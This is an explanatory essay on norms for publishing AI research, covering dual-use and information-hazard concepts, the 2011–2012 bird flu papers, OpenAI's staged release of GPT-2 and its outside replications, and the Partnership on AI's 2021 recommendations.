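# Recommendations for publishing AI research and how they relate to government guidance

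## What it means to publish AI research responsibly

Artificial intelligence researchers post papers online, often before any journal or conference has reviewed them, and many also release the code and data behind the results, and sometimes the trained model. This lets other researchers check findings and build on them, but it also helps people who want to commit fraud or break into computers. Publishing responsibly, in the sense that became common after 2018, means considering the downstream consequences of a research output (its effects on society once others apply it) before deciding whether to make it public and in what form. This check is called publication review, whether a lone author, a company committee or a conference carries it out.

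"Publication" and "release" overlap but differ in meaning. Publication means making any research output public, including papers, preprints, blog posts, code, data and models. Release means giving people outside the developer access to a model, either by download or through a service the developer hosts. A company can release a model without explaining how it was built, and a university group can publish a paper about a model that nobody else can use.

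### What a laboratory can share, and how

An AI project produces several things that a laboratory can share or keep private, and each helps a recipient in a different way. One of these is the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. A model is called open-weight if anyone can download its weights.

| Output | What a recipient gains | Ways to hold part of it back |
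|---|---|---|
| Idea | Knowledge that something is possible and worth trying | Say nothing, or leave a harmful use undescribed |
| Paper | The method and results | Delay it, or leave out details |
| Code | A working implementation, for those with the skill to use it | Share an older or partial version, or share on request |
| Data | Material to train or test a model | Share a smaller or filtered set |
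| Model weights | A finished model, without the cost of training it | Start with a smaller model, or with vetted recipients |
| Hosted access | Use of the model on the developer's machines | Check accounts, limit the rate of use, block some requests |

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, sort publication choices by content, timing and distribution. A laboratory that wants neither full publication nor silence can delay publication for a fixed period or until some event, such as another group announcing the same result. It can redact the details that a reader would need to repeat the finding. In a staged release, it releases a model in steps, by size, capability or group of users, with time between steps to study the effects. It can also restrict who receives the work. For models, the most common restriction is structured access, in which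 people use the model under the developer's conditions and the developer keeps the weights. Ovadya and Whittlestone mention Lyrebird, a voice-cloning company that made its users speak particular phrases so that nobody could easily clone another person's voice from an existing recording.

Releasing a model's weights is a special case because it cannot be undone. A July 2024 report by the NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, explains that a developer can remove the file from a download site, but people who already have it can still share it. They can also retrain the model until its safeguards are gone, without the developer knowing. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe such releases as one-directional, since a developer can open a closed model later but can never close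 an open one. They therefore want lower alarm thresholds in pre-release tests when a developer plans to release the weights of a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time). Some of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops such models and whose own releases this advice would slow down.

### Dual use, information hazard, marginal risk

Dual-use research has legitimate purposes but could also be used to cause serious harm, and much of AI fits this description. Software that holds a convincing conversation can support people or manipulate them, and there is no obvious way to build software that can only do the first. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the conflation problem, meaning that achieving the field's ordinary goals may immediately create a weapon.

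The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes the danger of specific data, such as a weapon blueprint, from the danger of an idea, which may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. It also describes attention hazards, in which drawing attention to facts that are already public can help an adversary who does not know which of many possible attacks would work. A clumsy attempt to hide information can have the same effect by signaling its value. These dangers can call for opposite responses. For example, publicizing voice-cloning fraud may push telephone companies to make caller numbers harder to fake, but it may also give new fraudsters the idea.

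Marginal risk is the risk that a publication adds to what people could already do without it. A model that gives instructions for picking a lock adds little risk if a search engine returns the same instructions. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. They judged the research at the time insufficient to determine how much these models added to dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. NTIA took up the idea the same year, counting a risk as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology and from smaller models, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation.

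NTIA cautioned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release. Research also advances in small steps, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the slow drip problem, so a reviewer who compares each model only with its predecessor may approve every one while the total risk climbs.

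### The call to rethink openness, and the quarrel over it

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., February 2018) asked AI researchers to reconsider sharing everything by default. The report began with a workshop in Oxford a year earlier, and its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, among others. Laboratories already withheld some results, mostly to protect intellectual property, and the report suggested that public safety might sometimes be a reason too.

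Brundage and colleagues offered questions for study rather than a fixed rule. They asked whether papers in sensitive areas, such as digital security, should go through a risk assessment before publication, whether a provider could let customers use a capability on its own machines while keeping the code, and whether organisations with good security could share some results only among themselves. They described openness as a scale, from a vague description of an achievement to the full package of code, trained model and tutorial. The less a laboratory shares, the more skill and computing power others need to repeat the work, whether they are honest researchers or criminals. Brundage and colleagues also feared that companies would use their proposal to cite misuse when the real reason was competition, and asked anyone who withholds work to give the reasons publicly. They thought that export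 controls, which governments had applied to encryption, should be avoided for AI or at least approached very cautiously.

Within a year the argument had become bitter, after OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) tried to identify what the two camps disagreed about. They began with the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI. Its drafters thought it prudent to restrict dissemination when misuse would probably endanger public health or safety, but in another principle they wrote that AI research "should remain open and accessible to all."

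Whittlestone and Ovadya suspected that most of the disagreement comes from differing beliefs about facts, though some people value openness in itself and will reject any restriction. People disagree about how large the risks are on each side, since withholding research also does damage by concentrating control over AI in a few wealthy groups and countries. They also disagree about whether restriction works. Sceptics expect another group to publish the same thing soon, while supporters reply that even a short delay gives time to prepare defences. Finally, people disagree about how soon far more capable systems will arrive. Those who expect them soon will want rules in place early, even if present models do not need them, while those who expect a long wait see only the drawbacks of such rules.

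Part of this disagreement can be tested, because researchers can measure how fast other groups reproduce a result. Events have since favored those who wanted to prepare early. By 2026, Tse and colleagues could cite a United Nations scientific panel on the urgency of managing dual-use capabilities. That does not settle whether restriction works, and both camps kept borrowing their arguments on this point from computer security.

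### How computer security handles a flaw

For decades, security researchers who find flaws in software have had to decide when to publish them. They usually use coordinated disclosure, also known as responsible disclosure. The researcher first reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company that makes the software. The two agree on a period of silence, during which the vendor writes a repair, or patch, and sends it to users. Then the researcher publishes. When a flaw affects many companies, a coordinating body such as a computer emergency response team can manage the process. Brundage and colleagues add that such schemes often protect researchers from legal action by the vendor, and that researchers often publish a demonstration that an attack is possible instead of a finished attack tool.

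Secrecy in this scheme is short and has a purpose. One of the students who rebuilt GPT-2 in 2019 noted that software researchers often wait only about a month, while OpenAI took several months. Other critics of withholding drew on the same tradition, arguing that attackers will find the flaw anyway, that defenders need to study it, and that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on nobody understanding it.

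### Attackers, defenders and the missing patch

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether those arguments hold outside software. They observe that one publication can help both people who want to misuse a technology and those who want to stop them, so whether it does security more harm than good depends on how much each side gains.

Publication doesn't help attackers who cannot apply the knowledge, or who would have had it anyway because they could work it out themselves or get it from one another. It most helps those who are able enough to use a result but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A new scientific insight helps skilled teams that had narrowly missed it. Code helps less skilled attackers, since experts could rebuild it from the paper,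 and weights help those who lack the money to train a model.

Researchers also often argue that their paper changes little because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude this argument because, if every laboratory relied on it, all of them would publish and each could say that it made no difference. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. This differs substantially from the usual meaning of marginal risk, and a reader who rejects it will judge publication harmless far more often.

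Defenders, like attackers, gain from a publication only if it gives them knowledge they don't already have and can use. But defenders also need a fix. Someone has to be willing to look for one, it has to exist, and it has to reach everyone who is exposed. Software flaws meet these conditions well. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

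In other fields, publication helps defenders less. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices and apartment buildings. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility, since the only complete remedy was for each building to give up its master key. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because publishing a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

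Shevlane and Dafoe consider much of AI closer to the locks than to the software. AI systems do things that normally require a human, so their misuse tends to exploit ordinary social life. When criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone to obtain money, they exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody could patch or would want to. Warning the public also has a drawback, since people who learn to distrust what they hear and read may come to distrust what is true.

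Shevlane and Dafoe have two doubts about relying on AI to detect AI-generated content. First, an attacker can test content against the detector. The makers of Grover, a University of Washington model that wrote fake news for research, found that once a detector had filtered Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to catch unless the detector could train on many of them. Second, a detector that works may still be impractical. For example, catching cloned voices could require surveillance of phone calls. They add that the defenders are often companies like Facebook, which have large research staffs and are the most likely to discover an insight without a published paper.

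They tentatively conclude that publication will do net damage to security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often in AI than in computer security. They measured nothing and left out every benefit of openness other than security, so their argument alone is not enough reason for a laboratory to withhold research. It remains useful for showing which facts matter. AI that finds flaws in software, for instance, does not fit neatly into their categories, because a vendor can patch each flaw but patching does not remove the ability to find the next one.

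### An example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. A laboratory has a new way to clone a voice from a few seconds of speech, and it expects another group to publish the same method in six months. Once the method is public, fraud costs victims $1 million a month until banks install a detector. Engineers need eight months to build the detector after they receive the method. Legitimate uses, such as restoring patients' voices, are worth $0.4 million a month.

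| Plan | Fraud before the detector is ready | Fraud losses | Benefit lost by waiting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | Months 0 to 8 | $8.0m | $0 | $8.0m |
| Withhold and tell nobody | Months 6 to 14 | $8.0m | $2.4m | $10.4m |
| Withhold, but give the method to the banks' engineers | Months 6 to 8 | $2.0m | $2.4m | $4.4m |

Delaying publication by six months is useful only if defenders are told about the research early. Otherwise, they start working on defenses at the same time as attackers start working on attacks.

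The result changes with the assumptions. If no detector can ever work, withholding alone is worthwhile, because six months without fraud save $6 million and cost $2.4 million in lost benefit. If the other group also holds back, the laboratory can wait until the detector is in place and publish in month eight, with no fraud and a cost of $3.2 million. The six-month figure is therefore a guess about what other people will decide, which is why Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to think about the whole field.

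### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The cheapest plan in the table depends on a channel that reaches only defenders. Biologists have found such a channel hard to build. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on how the H5N1 bird flu virus might become able to spread between mammals. The work could help health agencies watch for dangerous changes in wild strains, but some feared it could also help someone start a pandemic.

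The US government sent both manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises it on research of this kind. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, print the general findings and leave out the details that would allow others to repeat the work. Health officials and scientists with a good reason to see the details were to get them separately.

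No system existed for deciding which laboratories in which countries qualified to receive the material, or for keeping it from leaking. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 supported publishing the papers in full after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. It judged that the revised texts would not immediately enable misuse, and it gave more weight to their value for surveillance. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

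People still disagree about whether the episode proves that redaction does not work. It seems safer to conclude that redaction failed because there was no distribution system, and that the review came very late, when the experiments were over and Fouchier had already described his at a conference. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest assessing risk at the start of a project for much the same reason, although they admit that this is harder in AI, where researchers often build general capabilities without one particular use in mind.

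### Who can insist

The two teams faced four kinds of pressure, which differ in who can enforce them and how. One is the law, which applies whether or not a researcher agrees with it, and the state can punish anyone who breaks it. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as subject to export control, so he had to get a licence before sending the final version abroad.

A funder can set conditions on a grant and stop it, but has no control over a laboratory that never applied for one. The US National Institutes of Health had supported both projects, and in March 2012 the government told its agencies to screen the life-science research they fund for dual-use risks, the first of several versions of those rules.

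The board's recommendation was official guidance, meaning a government's non-binding advice or voluntary framework, so the editors of the two journals could lawfully have ignored it. NTIA's 2024 report on open weights is also official guidance.

Professional norms come from researchers. In January 2012 leading influenza scientists announced a voluntary pause in this line of work, and no official could have fined anyone who broke it. Such norms can still have consequences when editors or conference organisers adopt them. Brundage and colleagues note that some leading security conferences consider how authors handled disclosure when deciding which papers to accept. Neither funders nor editors have control over a company that trains AI models with its own money and announces them on its own website.

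## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, was in that position on 14 February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 on its website but withheld the full version. A language model learns to predict the next word in a text, which also lets it write. OpenAI took the training text from eight million web pages linked in Reddit posts that other users had upvoted. The full model had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Given a sentence or two, it could continue for a page in fairly coherent prose. It also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water, and only about half of its attempts were reasonable even on familiar topics like Brexit.

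In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people could use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, post abusive or faked content on social media, and send spam and phishing messages, all on a large scale. It therefore withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset, but published a technical paper, code for generating text, and a version of the model less than a tenth the size.

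OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could rebuild the model and publish it. It expected only that fewer groups could do so at first, and that the field would have more time to discuss what such systems might do. The post's seven signers included Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, who had worked on the 2018 report that asked researchers to reconsider openness.

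### Four models in nine months

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model | What OpenAI and others studied next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Paper and code for generating text | How people used the small model, and how soon others could copy the large one |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple detector | Misuse, bias and detection, with partners who had the larger models |
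| 20 August | 774 million | A model-sharing agreement and a first technical report | How credible readers found each size, and whether extremists could adapt the model |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | Code, a stronger detector and a final report | |

OpenAI first reported the three smaller model sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later corrected them, so both sets of numbers appear in writing from 2019.

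The February post promised only a further public discussion in six months. OpenAI described the staged plan in May, when it released the second model. It judged that this model carried more risk of misuse than the smallest one but substantially less than the largest, and that many groups could already train a similar model. It also considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how much human help that took, and how much demand there was for good uses. This was close to a marginal-risk test, since OpenAI considered how close outsiders were to matching its models.

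In August, OpenAI planned to release the largest model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model gave it a reason to stop. By November, other groups had released larger language models, so withholding OpenAI's would have offered little protection. OpenAI released the model on schedule, partly to help researchers detect its output and partly to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

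### The partners and their agreement

Four research groups received GPT-2 models that had not yet been released to the public. Cornell University studied whether readers believe machine-written disinformation. A center on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists could use GPT-2. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors of machine-written text still work after someone retrains the model on specialised text, and whether a detector built for one language model works on another.

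Each group worked under a legal agreement that allowed only non-commercial use. OpenAI published the text of the agreement so that other laboratories could adapt it for similar arrangements. This was an early form of access for selected users, which developers used on a much larger scale in 2026.

Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, credited OpenAI's sharing of GPT-2 with reducing the advantage that secrecy gives large institutions over small ones. Crootof, a law professor, was not a complete outsider, since she had commented on a draft of OpenAI's February post. Sharing with four American institutions, all chosen by OpenAI, could reduce that advantage only slightly. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long report from Stanford University, adds that testers in such arrangements may worry about losing their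 early access if they publish unflattering results. It suggests that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets access.

### What the studies found

OpenAI published the results in its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), and in the posts that accompanied each release.

The Cornell researchers asked about 200 people per model to rate the credibility of its text on a scale of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. In earlier Cornell research, 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more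 cautious. A person had picked some of the samples in that research, to imitate the way a disinformation team would work, so the results reflected the person's choices as well as the model's ability.

These scores measure whether readers found an article credible, not whether it changed their minds. They also don't compare the model with a cheap human writer, which is the comparison that matters for marginal risk. OpenAI had worried mainly about the volume of text the model could produce, and readers' ratings of a few samples are little help in judging that.

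Solaiman and colleagues first tested whether GPT-2's output could be detected by a simple program that counts words and pairs of words. It correctly classified text from the smallest model 88 percent of the time and text from the largest 74 percent of the time. When the models chose each word from only the 40 most likely candidates, a common setting, accuracy rose to 97 and 93 percent. A stronger detector, which OpenAI made by retraining another language model, recognised about 95 percent of the largest model's output.

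OpenAI had estimated in August that a working detection system would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. To see why, suppose that a machine wrote 1,000 of the 100,000 posts on a website, and that a detector is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds of text. It would catch 950 machine-written posts but wrongly flag 4,950 human ones, so most of the posts it flagged would be human-written. At 99.9 percent, it would catch 999 and wrongly flag 99. Detection would also be harder in practice than in the tests, since a forger can retrain the model or keep only the samples that get past the detector. OpenAI concluded that detection would also need human judgment and information about where a text came from.

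**Misuse.** The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions (white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism) and found that it could then produce propaganda for each. OpenAI monitored online forums for attempts at misuse and saw some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted much of the talk, which had faded by mid-May. If so, withholding the model had itself created a small attention hazard.

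Unskilled people discuss their plans on forums, but a state-backed group would be unlikely to announce its work there. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Its phrase "no strong evidence of misuse" therefore fairly describes what it found, but is weak evidence about whether the most capable actors misused GPT-2.

OpenAI's staff tested GPT-2 for bias by giving it prompts about gender, race and religion and examining how it continued them. Crootof mentions their finding that GPT-2 tended to associate the word "criminal" with men. OpenAI used the findings to write a model card, a short document to warn users about a model's weaknesses. OpenAI described the tests as qualitative and incomplete and asked the field to develop common standards. The tests showed that GPT-2 had biases, but users could not work out from them how often these would matter in a particular application.

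### Outsiders rebuild the model

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two attempts became well known, and they ended differently.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced on 6 June that he had rebuilt the full model and would publish it on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that the project had taken about 200 hours and €600 to €800. Those figures exclude the specialised processors, the most expensive part, which Google had lent him free of charge under a research program that required no formal qualifications.

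Leahy then spent an hour talking with three OpenAI researchers, who did not persuade him. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, persuaded him in a later conversation. On 13 June, in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019), Leahy announced that he would keep the model private. He still stood by most of his original arguments, but he now thought that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before then.

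His copy also turned out to be poor. In an *Addendum* (2019), Leahy reported its scores on standard tests of text prediction, where lower is better. On one of them, LAMBADA, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model 109.47. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had released, but he still held it back, because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model and because publishing it would undermine his message. One commenter on the forum LessWrong called this restraint purely symbolic, which seems right as far as immediate harm goes. Another participant reported that Leahy agreed.

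The second attempt came from Brown University, after OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter model. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students with no experience in language modeling, trained a model the size of the full GPT-2 and put the weights online. In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the computing time, which Google again provided, at about $50,000. On most datasets their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's.

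The Brown students gave two reasons for publishing their model. They argued that many others could do the same, so OpenAI's delay offered little security, and that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. They took the second argument, and most of their code, from the team behind Grover, a fake-news generator. The Grover team had held back its largest model, partly because of OpenAI's example, but had published its software, which the students adapted with few changes. OpenAI could keep its own training code private but could not control what other laboratories published.

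Other developers followed OpenAI's example for a time. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI software, limited its release of a chatbot based on GPT-2. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, reasoning that models of that size were already public. This restraint was voluntary, and a single group that disagreed was able to put a full-size model online.

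### The criticisms and OpenAI's answers

The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Many thought that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract press coverage. Others suggested that the laboratory rename itself "ClosedAI". According to a commentary by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, people who worked on AI policy mostly approved of the attempt to start a norm, "even if this particular work was not especially risky". The two groups were partly judging different things, since the researchers asked whether GPT-2 was dangerous and the policy experts asked whether the field should practise before something dangerous arrived.

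No one outside OpenAI can be sure of its motives. To address this kind of suspicion, Crootof and the 2018 report both recommend that a laboratory publicly explain its reasons and describe what its system can do. OpenAI did much of this, but it chose the first samples by hand, as it admitted in a footnote, and outsiders could not check how typical they were until it shared the full model with partners.

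The complaint about replication was stronger, since researchers could not properly repeat the work without the dataset or the training code. OpenAI responded in part by publishing some of the training text and about 250,000 sample outputs for each model and setting. Its staff also helped Leahy evaluate his model, but Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times to reach the original researchers with questions and failed.

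OpenAI had acknowledged on the first day that others could copy GPT-2, which was the premise of the objection that withholding it would then offer little protection. OpenAI based its case for withholding the model on the time before others could copy it.

### Whether the delay bought useful time

According to the Stanford report, OpenAI wanted time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society get used to large language models.

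The work on bias produced a model card and some informal tests, which OpenAI could have finished much sooner. Preparation for misuse went further because partners had the strongest model before the public did. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, waiting under that condition helps defenders more than attackers. But the resulting defence was a detector that OpenAI considered too inaccurate to use alone, and nobody has shown that any platform was better protected when the full model was released in November than it would have been in February.

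The last stage is the hardest to defend on safety grounds. On Cornell's credibility scale, the 774-million-parameter model scored 0.65 points higher than the 355-million-parameter model, and the full model added only another 0.19. So after 20 August OpenAI was withholding a small improvement in credibility, and the Brown students published their own version before OpenAI released the full model eleven weeks later.

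The strongest result of the staged release was the discussion it prompted. Within months, several developers had limited their own releases and explained why, and Leahy had publicly changed his plans. Crootof and CSET both regarded this discussion as the main achievement. It depended more on the controversy than on the length of the delay, and a shorter delay might have been as effective.

It is impossible to say whether the delay prevented any harm. No one found serious misuse of the smaller models, or of the full model by the time of its release. That could equally be because caution worked or because GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing. A fair test would require comparison with a similar model released in full on the first day.

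The people involved in the staged release have since disagreed about it. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes at length from an essay in which Clark, who had moved to the AI company Anthropic, looked back at the decision. Clark compared forecasting AI risks to betting on a market, where a person can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. He saw this as a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy.

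In 2025 OpenAI described the episode as an example of "outsized caution", which it blamed on an old belief that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) would arrive in one sudden leap. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brundage, who had left the company by then, accused it of rewriting history. He argued that releasing GPT-2 in steps was already the gradual approach that OpenAI now claimed to have learned. He was defending his own work, but he seems to be right about the reasons, since in February 2019 OpenAI wrote about spam, fake news and impersonation, not a sudden leap. Even so, nine months was probably too long for risks of that kind, judging by the evidence from the final stage.

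Staged release remained in use after the debate over GPT-2 ended. Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report, later wrote in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. As an example of how easily staged release can fail, she cited Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI offered through a hosted service in 2022 before releasing the weights. Someone leaked the weights after 12 days.

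### No government rule, and three recommendations

OpenAI made each of these decisions alone. No law required it to withhold GPT-2 or to publish it, no agency reviewed the model, and OpenAI cited no official guidance. The only rule it quoted was from its own 2018 charter, in which it predicted that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. The biologists with the bird flu papers, by contrast, had an advisory board to answer to. In October 2019 Crootof could find only a few documents that mentioned limited release as an option, and the closest to official guidance was a checklist that a European Union expert group was still testing.

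OpenAI wanted governments to act as observers. In February it urged them to monitor the spread and social effects of AI and measure how quickly its capabilities were growing, so that laboratories and officials would have better evidence for decisions about publication. Clark still supported that proposal five years later, but warned that governments rarely give back powers once they have them.

For the field itself, Solaiman and colleagues made three recommendations:

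- Develop frameworks for weighing the benefits of a release against its risks. OpenAI had assembled its own list of factors as it went along and remained unsure about several of them.
- Build the means for many organisations to share the work of analysing risks. The four partnerships were a small trial of this, and each had needed a legal agreement first.
- Set up channels through which laboratories can talk to each other before they publish. OpenAI had found it hard even to learn whom to contact about an unreleased model, and the conversations touched on commercial secrets.

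Crootof wanted the first of these to go beyond OpenAI's studies, which mainly covered deliberate misuse and bias. She added accidents, slow changes to society, whether a harm could be reversed, whether its victims would ever learn of it, and what the public loses when research stays private. She also asked whether the researchers, their institution, an independent board or a government should weigh these factors. OpenAI had done so itself by default in 2019. It took the wider problem to the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and civil-society groups, which had begun a project on publication norms that summer.

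## The Partnership on AI's six recommendations of 2021

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit organisation in which technology companies, universities, campaign groups and media organisations develop shared advice on AI. Apple, Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), IBM, Microsoft, Google and Google's laboratory DeepMind initially funded it with multi-year grants. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, six directors from non-profit groups joined the board in 2017, and the membership grew to more than 50 organisations.

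Companies and charitable funders still share the cost. Each for-profit member contributes yearly, and in 2020 Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, committed $500,000 over two years. The Partnership on AI (2026) has since announced $500,000 from Humanity AI, a pooled philanthropic fund. The rules in the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* are meant to stop companies from buying conclusions. The main corporate funding comes as general donations, which companies cannot tie to a project. Companies and non-profits hold equal numbers of board seats, and directors approve the overall research plan but do not decide what a project finds.

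These rules make it hard for one company to dictate a recommendation. But the Partnership was partly funded by companies whose laboratories were among those it was preparing to advise on what to publish, and it could not make any of the companies comply.

### How the white paper came about

The project on publication norms took about two years. OpenAI, which was then releasing GPT-2 in stages, co-hosted one of the early discussions. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* noted that some member organisations were already trying out processes based on the project. The Partnership also held workshops and small meetings, and studied how biologists and computer-security researchers handle dangerous findings, including in the bird flu dispute.

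The participants did not reach a consensus. Some researchers thought their job was to advance science and did not include responsibility for how their work was used. Others felt responsible but did not know what to do. Even those who shared the goal disagreed about methods and about how much openness to give up for safety.

The Partnership decided that AI research was moving too fast to wait for agreement, and on 6 May 2021 it published its advice in a white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. Rosie Campbell, a staff member, led the writing. Contributors came from organisations including Google, the publisher Springer Nature and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government advisory body. Miles Brundage and Toby Shevlane were among those who commented. The Partnership told readers not to take the paper as the view of any member, so the companies whose employees had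 contributed had not committed to following its advice.

The advice is for individual researchers, the people who lead research teams, and the organisers of conferences and journals. These groups are closest to peer review, in which other researchers check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, and they were well represented among the Partnership's members. The Partnership left advice for funders, product managers and policymakers to a later edition.

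### What the Partnership recommended

1. Researchers should disclose more in their papers: the size and purpose of the contribution, its downstream consequences, and the computing power used.
2. Researchers should make discussion of consequences a normal part of their work.
3. Research leaders should review consequences early in a project.
4. Research leaders should commend people who identify harmful consequences.
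5. Conferences and journals should assess, in peer review, how well authors discuss consequences.
6. Conferences and journals should judge the risk itself in a separate process.

Under the first recommendation, researchers state whether they offer a new technique or a small improvement on an existing one, and what it is for. The Partnership gives the example of software that manipulates video. Researchers could name a legitimate use for it, such as swapping faces in films, and point to safeguards, such as programs that detect altered images. They would then discuss harmful uses, such as fake sexual images of real people. The Partnership wants some discussion of this kind in every paper, even if no conference asks for it. It doesn't expect researchers to foresee everything, and regards the exercise partly as practice.

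Authors should report how much computing power they used. Other researchers need the figure to repeat the work, and readers can use it to estimate the environmental impact. It also shows what resources someone would need to build a similar model, as the Brown University students' estimate did for their copy of GPT-2. An attacker could use the same figure to work out how much money they would need.

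To make discussion of consequences normal, researchers can hold seminars on their own projects, ask managers and colleagues what they foresee, and work with people from other disciplines. The Partnership also suggests design fiction, in which people invent future products and stories about them to find effects that a technical discussion would miss.

**Research leaders.** Early review can range from a regular conversation to a formal approval procedure, and should be more thorough for work that has high-stakes uses or makes a large advance. In one suggested exercise, some team members invent ways to misuse the research while others invent countermeasures. Leaders can also bring in a social scientist, consult people the system might harm, and publish a description of their review process so others can learn from it.

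A team that finds a problem early can still change its plans. The Partnership argues that conferences and journals would rarely have to withhold a paper if teams did this routinely.

The Partnership decided against copying an official model for such reviews, the institutional review boards that check how federally funded research in the United States treats human participants. Companies pay for much AI research themselves, and the boards generally look at risks to participants rather than to society. The boards are also expensive to run. The Partnership preferred a lighter process and accepted that it would miss some risks at first.

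The recommendation to commend researchers who point out dangers responds to their fears that doing so may put off a funder, get a paper rejected on ethical grounds, let a rival publish first during a long review, or provoke public anger. Praise from a manager can improve a team's atmosphere, but it does little to make up for a lost paper or grant.

**Conferences and journals.** Under the Partnership's recommendation, ordinary reviewers assess how well a paper discusses the consequences of the research, just as they check whether the authors know the earlier literature. They can criticise a thin discussion and lower their assessment of the paper, but they do not decide whether the work is too dangerous to publish.

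That decision goes to a separate group of experts from several fields, because checking an experiment takes different skills from predicting misuse. The group reviews papers that seem to carry a significant risk but are otherwise good enough to accept. It first looks for a way to publish them, such as leaving out details, releasing the work in stages, or giving the code only to vetted people.

### How much to write, and what to do with an honest list

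As a rule of thumb, the Partnership says authors should reflect more when they contribute more. For a small improvement, a sentence or two citing someone else's discussion may be enough, while a breakthrough calls for a fuller discussion of its own. Otherwise, everyone who works on facial recognition would write the same paragraph about surveillance. The Partnership therefore asks authors to focus on what their own paper makes newly possible, an idea close to marginal risk.

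How close the research is to an application also matters. Someone who predicts people's economic behaviour can list the uses of their work, but an improvement to a general training technique has too many uses to list.

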